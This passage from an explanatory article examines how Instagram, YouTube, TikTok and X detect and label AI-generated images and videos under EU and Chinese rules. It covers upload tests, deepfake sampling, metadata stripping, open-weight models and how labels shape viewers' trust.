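|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| Total | 59 | 36 (61%) |

The image and video from OpenAI's tools carried both signed metadata and a watermark. Instagram and X labelled both files. TikTok labelled neither, and YouTube, which received only the video, did not label it. TikTok and YouTube had failed to act on marks that the generator supplied.

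The results look much better than those of a test by the publication Indicator earlier in 2026, in which Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube about half. The two tests used different sets of tools, so some of the improvement may come from the choice of files. The September test also came before the EU rule's deadline for older services, so repeating it now would better show what the deadline achieved.

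To study what ordinary users see, the same researchers also collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms in late August, mostly by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 500 by hand. Of the 400 that came from searches on sensitive subjects, 43 were deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) had an AI label, added either by the platform or by the creator with the platform's tool. With so few deepfakes, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

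### Files and models beyond reach

A label can disappear between the generator and the viewer. Platforms often strip metadata to save bandwidth and protect privacy, and cropping a picture can remove a logo in its corner. When the researchers downloaded their own uploads, most of the original hidden labels were gone, although those that OpenAI's and Google's detectors read survived. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own label into the file. If somebody downloads a labelled video from a platform other than TikTok and reposts it elsewhere, the second platform may therefore have no label to detect. China's rule that each platform must add its own metadata addresses this problem, as long as the next platform doesn't strip it out.

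Watermarks survive more, though how much more depends on their design. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor China requires companies to test whether detection works equally well across languages and groups of people. The paper also calls for tests against the compression that platforms around the world use.

Open-weight models are harder to refit because their developers can't update or recall copies on other people's computers. The developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone can download them and generate pictures at home. The AI Act's marking duty applies to open-source systems, so a website that runs such a model for European customers must mark its output. But software often adds the watermark in a separate step after the model has made the picture, so a user can skip it. Developers could build watermarks into future models,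 making them harder to remove, but people could keep using the old models.

Content made before the rules also stays as it was, because a generator that adds watermarks today cannot add one to a 2024 video that has already spread across the internet. Platforms can still label old posts, and the August study found labels on posts from earlier periods that the networks were still recommending. When a post has no hidden label, the platform has to rely on the creator's word or a classifier. YouTube introduced a new internal detection system in May 2026, and the labelled share of videos uploaded that summer rose sharply.

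### How much the largest services cover

Supporters of labelling can answer that most people don't run models at home. If a few large services make most of the AI content people see, marking their output would achieve a lot even if thousands of small tools ignored the rules. The audits partly support this argument. Eight of the ten companies using their own models marked images in 2025, before any EU duty applied, and nearly all the files from the ten tools in 2026 had hidden labels.

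But if most deepfakes on sensitive subjects came directly from those ten tools, around 61% of them should have had labels, as in the upload test. Only 33% did. Some of the unlabelled videos probably came from other tools or were made before the companies began marking, and others lost their labels after they were made. The study can't separate these causes. Labels were much more common on posts found by searching for words such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", whose creators were often open about using AI. People who want to deceive others have a reason to choose a tool that leaves no mark, or to remove the mark.

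Labels may also affect how people judge content without them. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels helped people recognise AI content, and others in which people became more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. If viewers come to expect a label on every fake, the two-thirds of deepfakes without one could become more convincing. Nobody has measured whether this has happened in China or the EU since the rules began.
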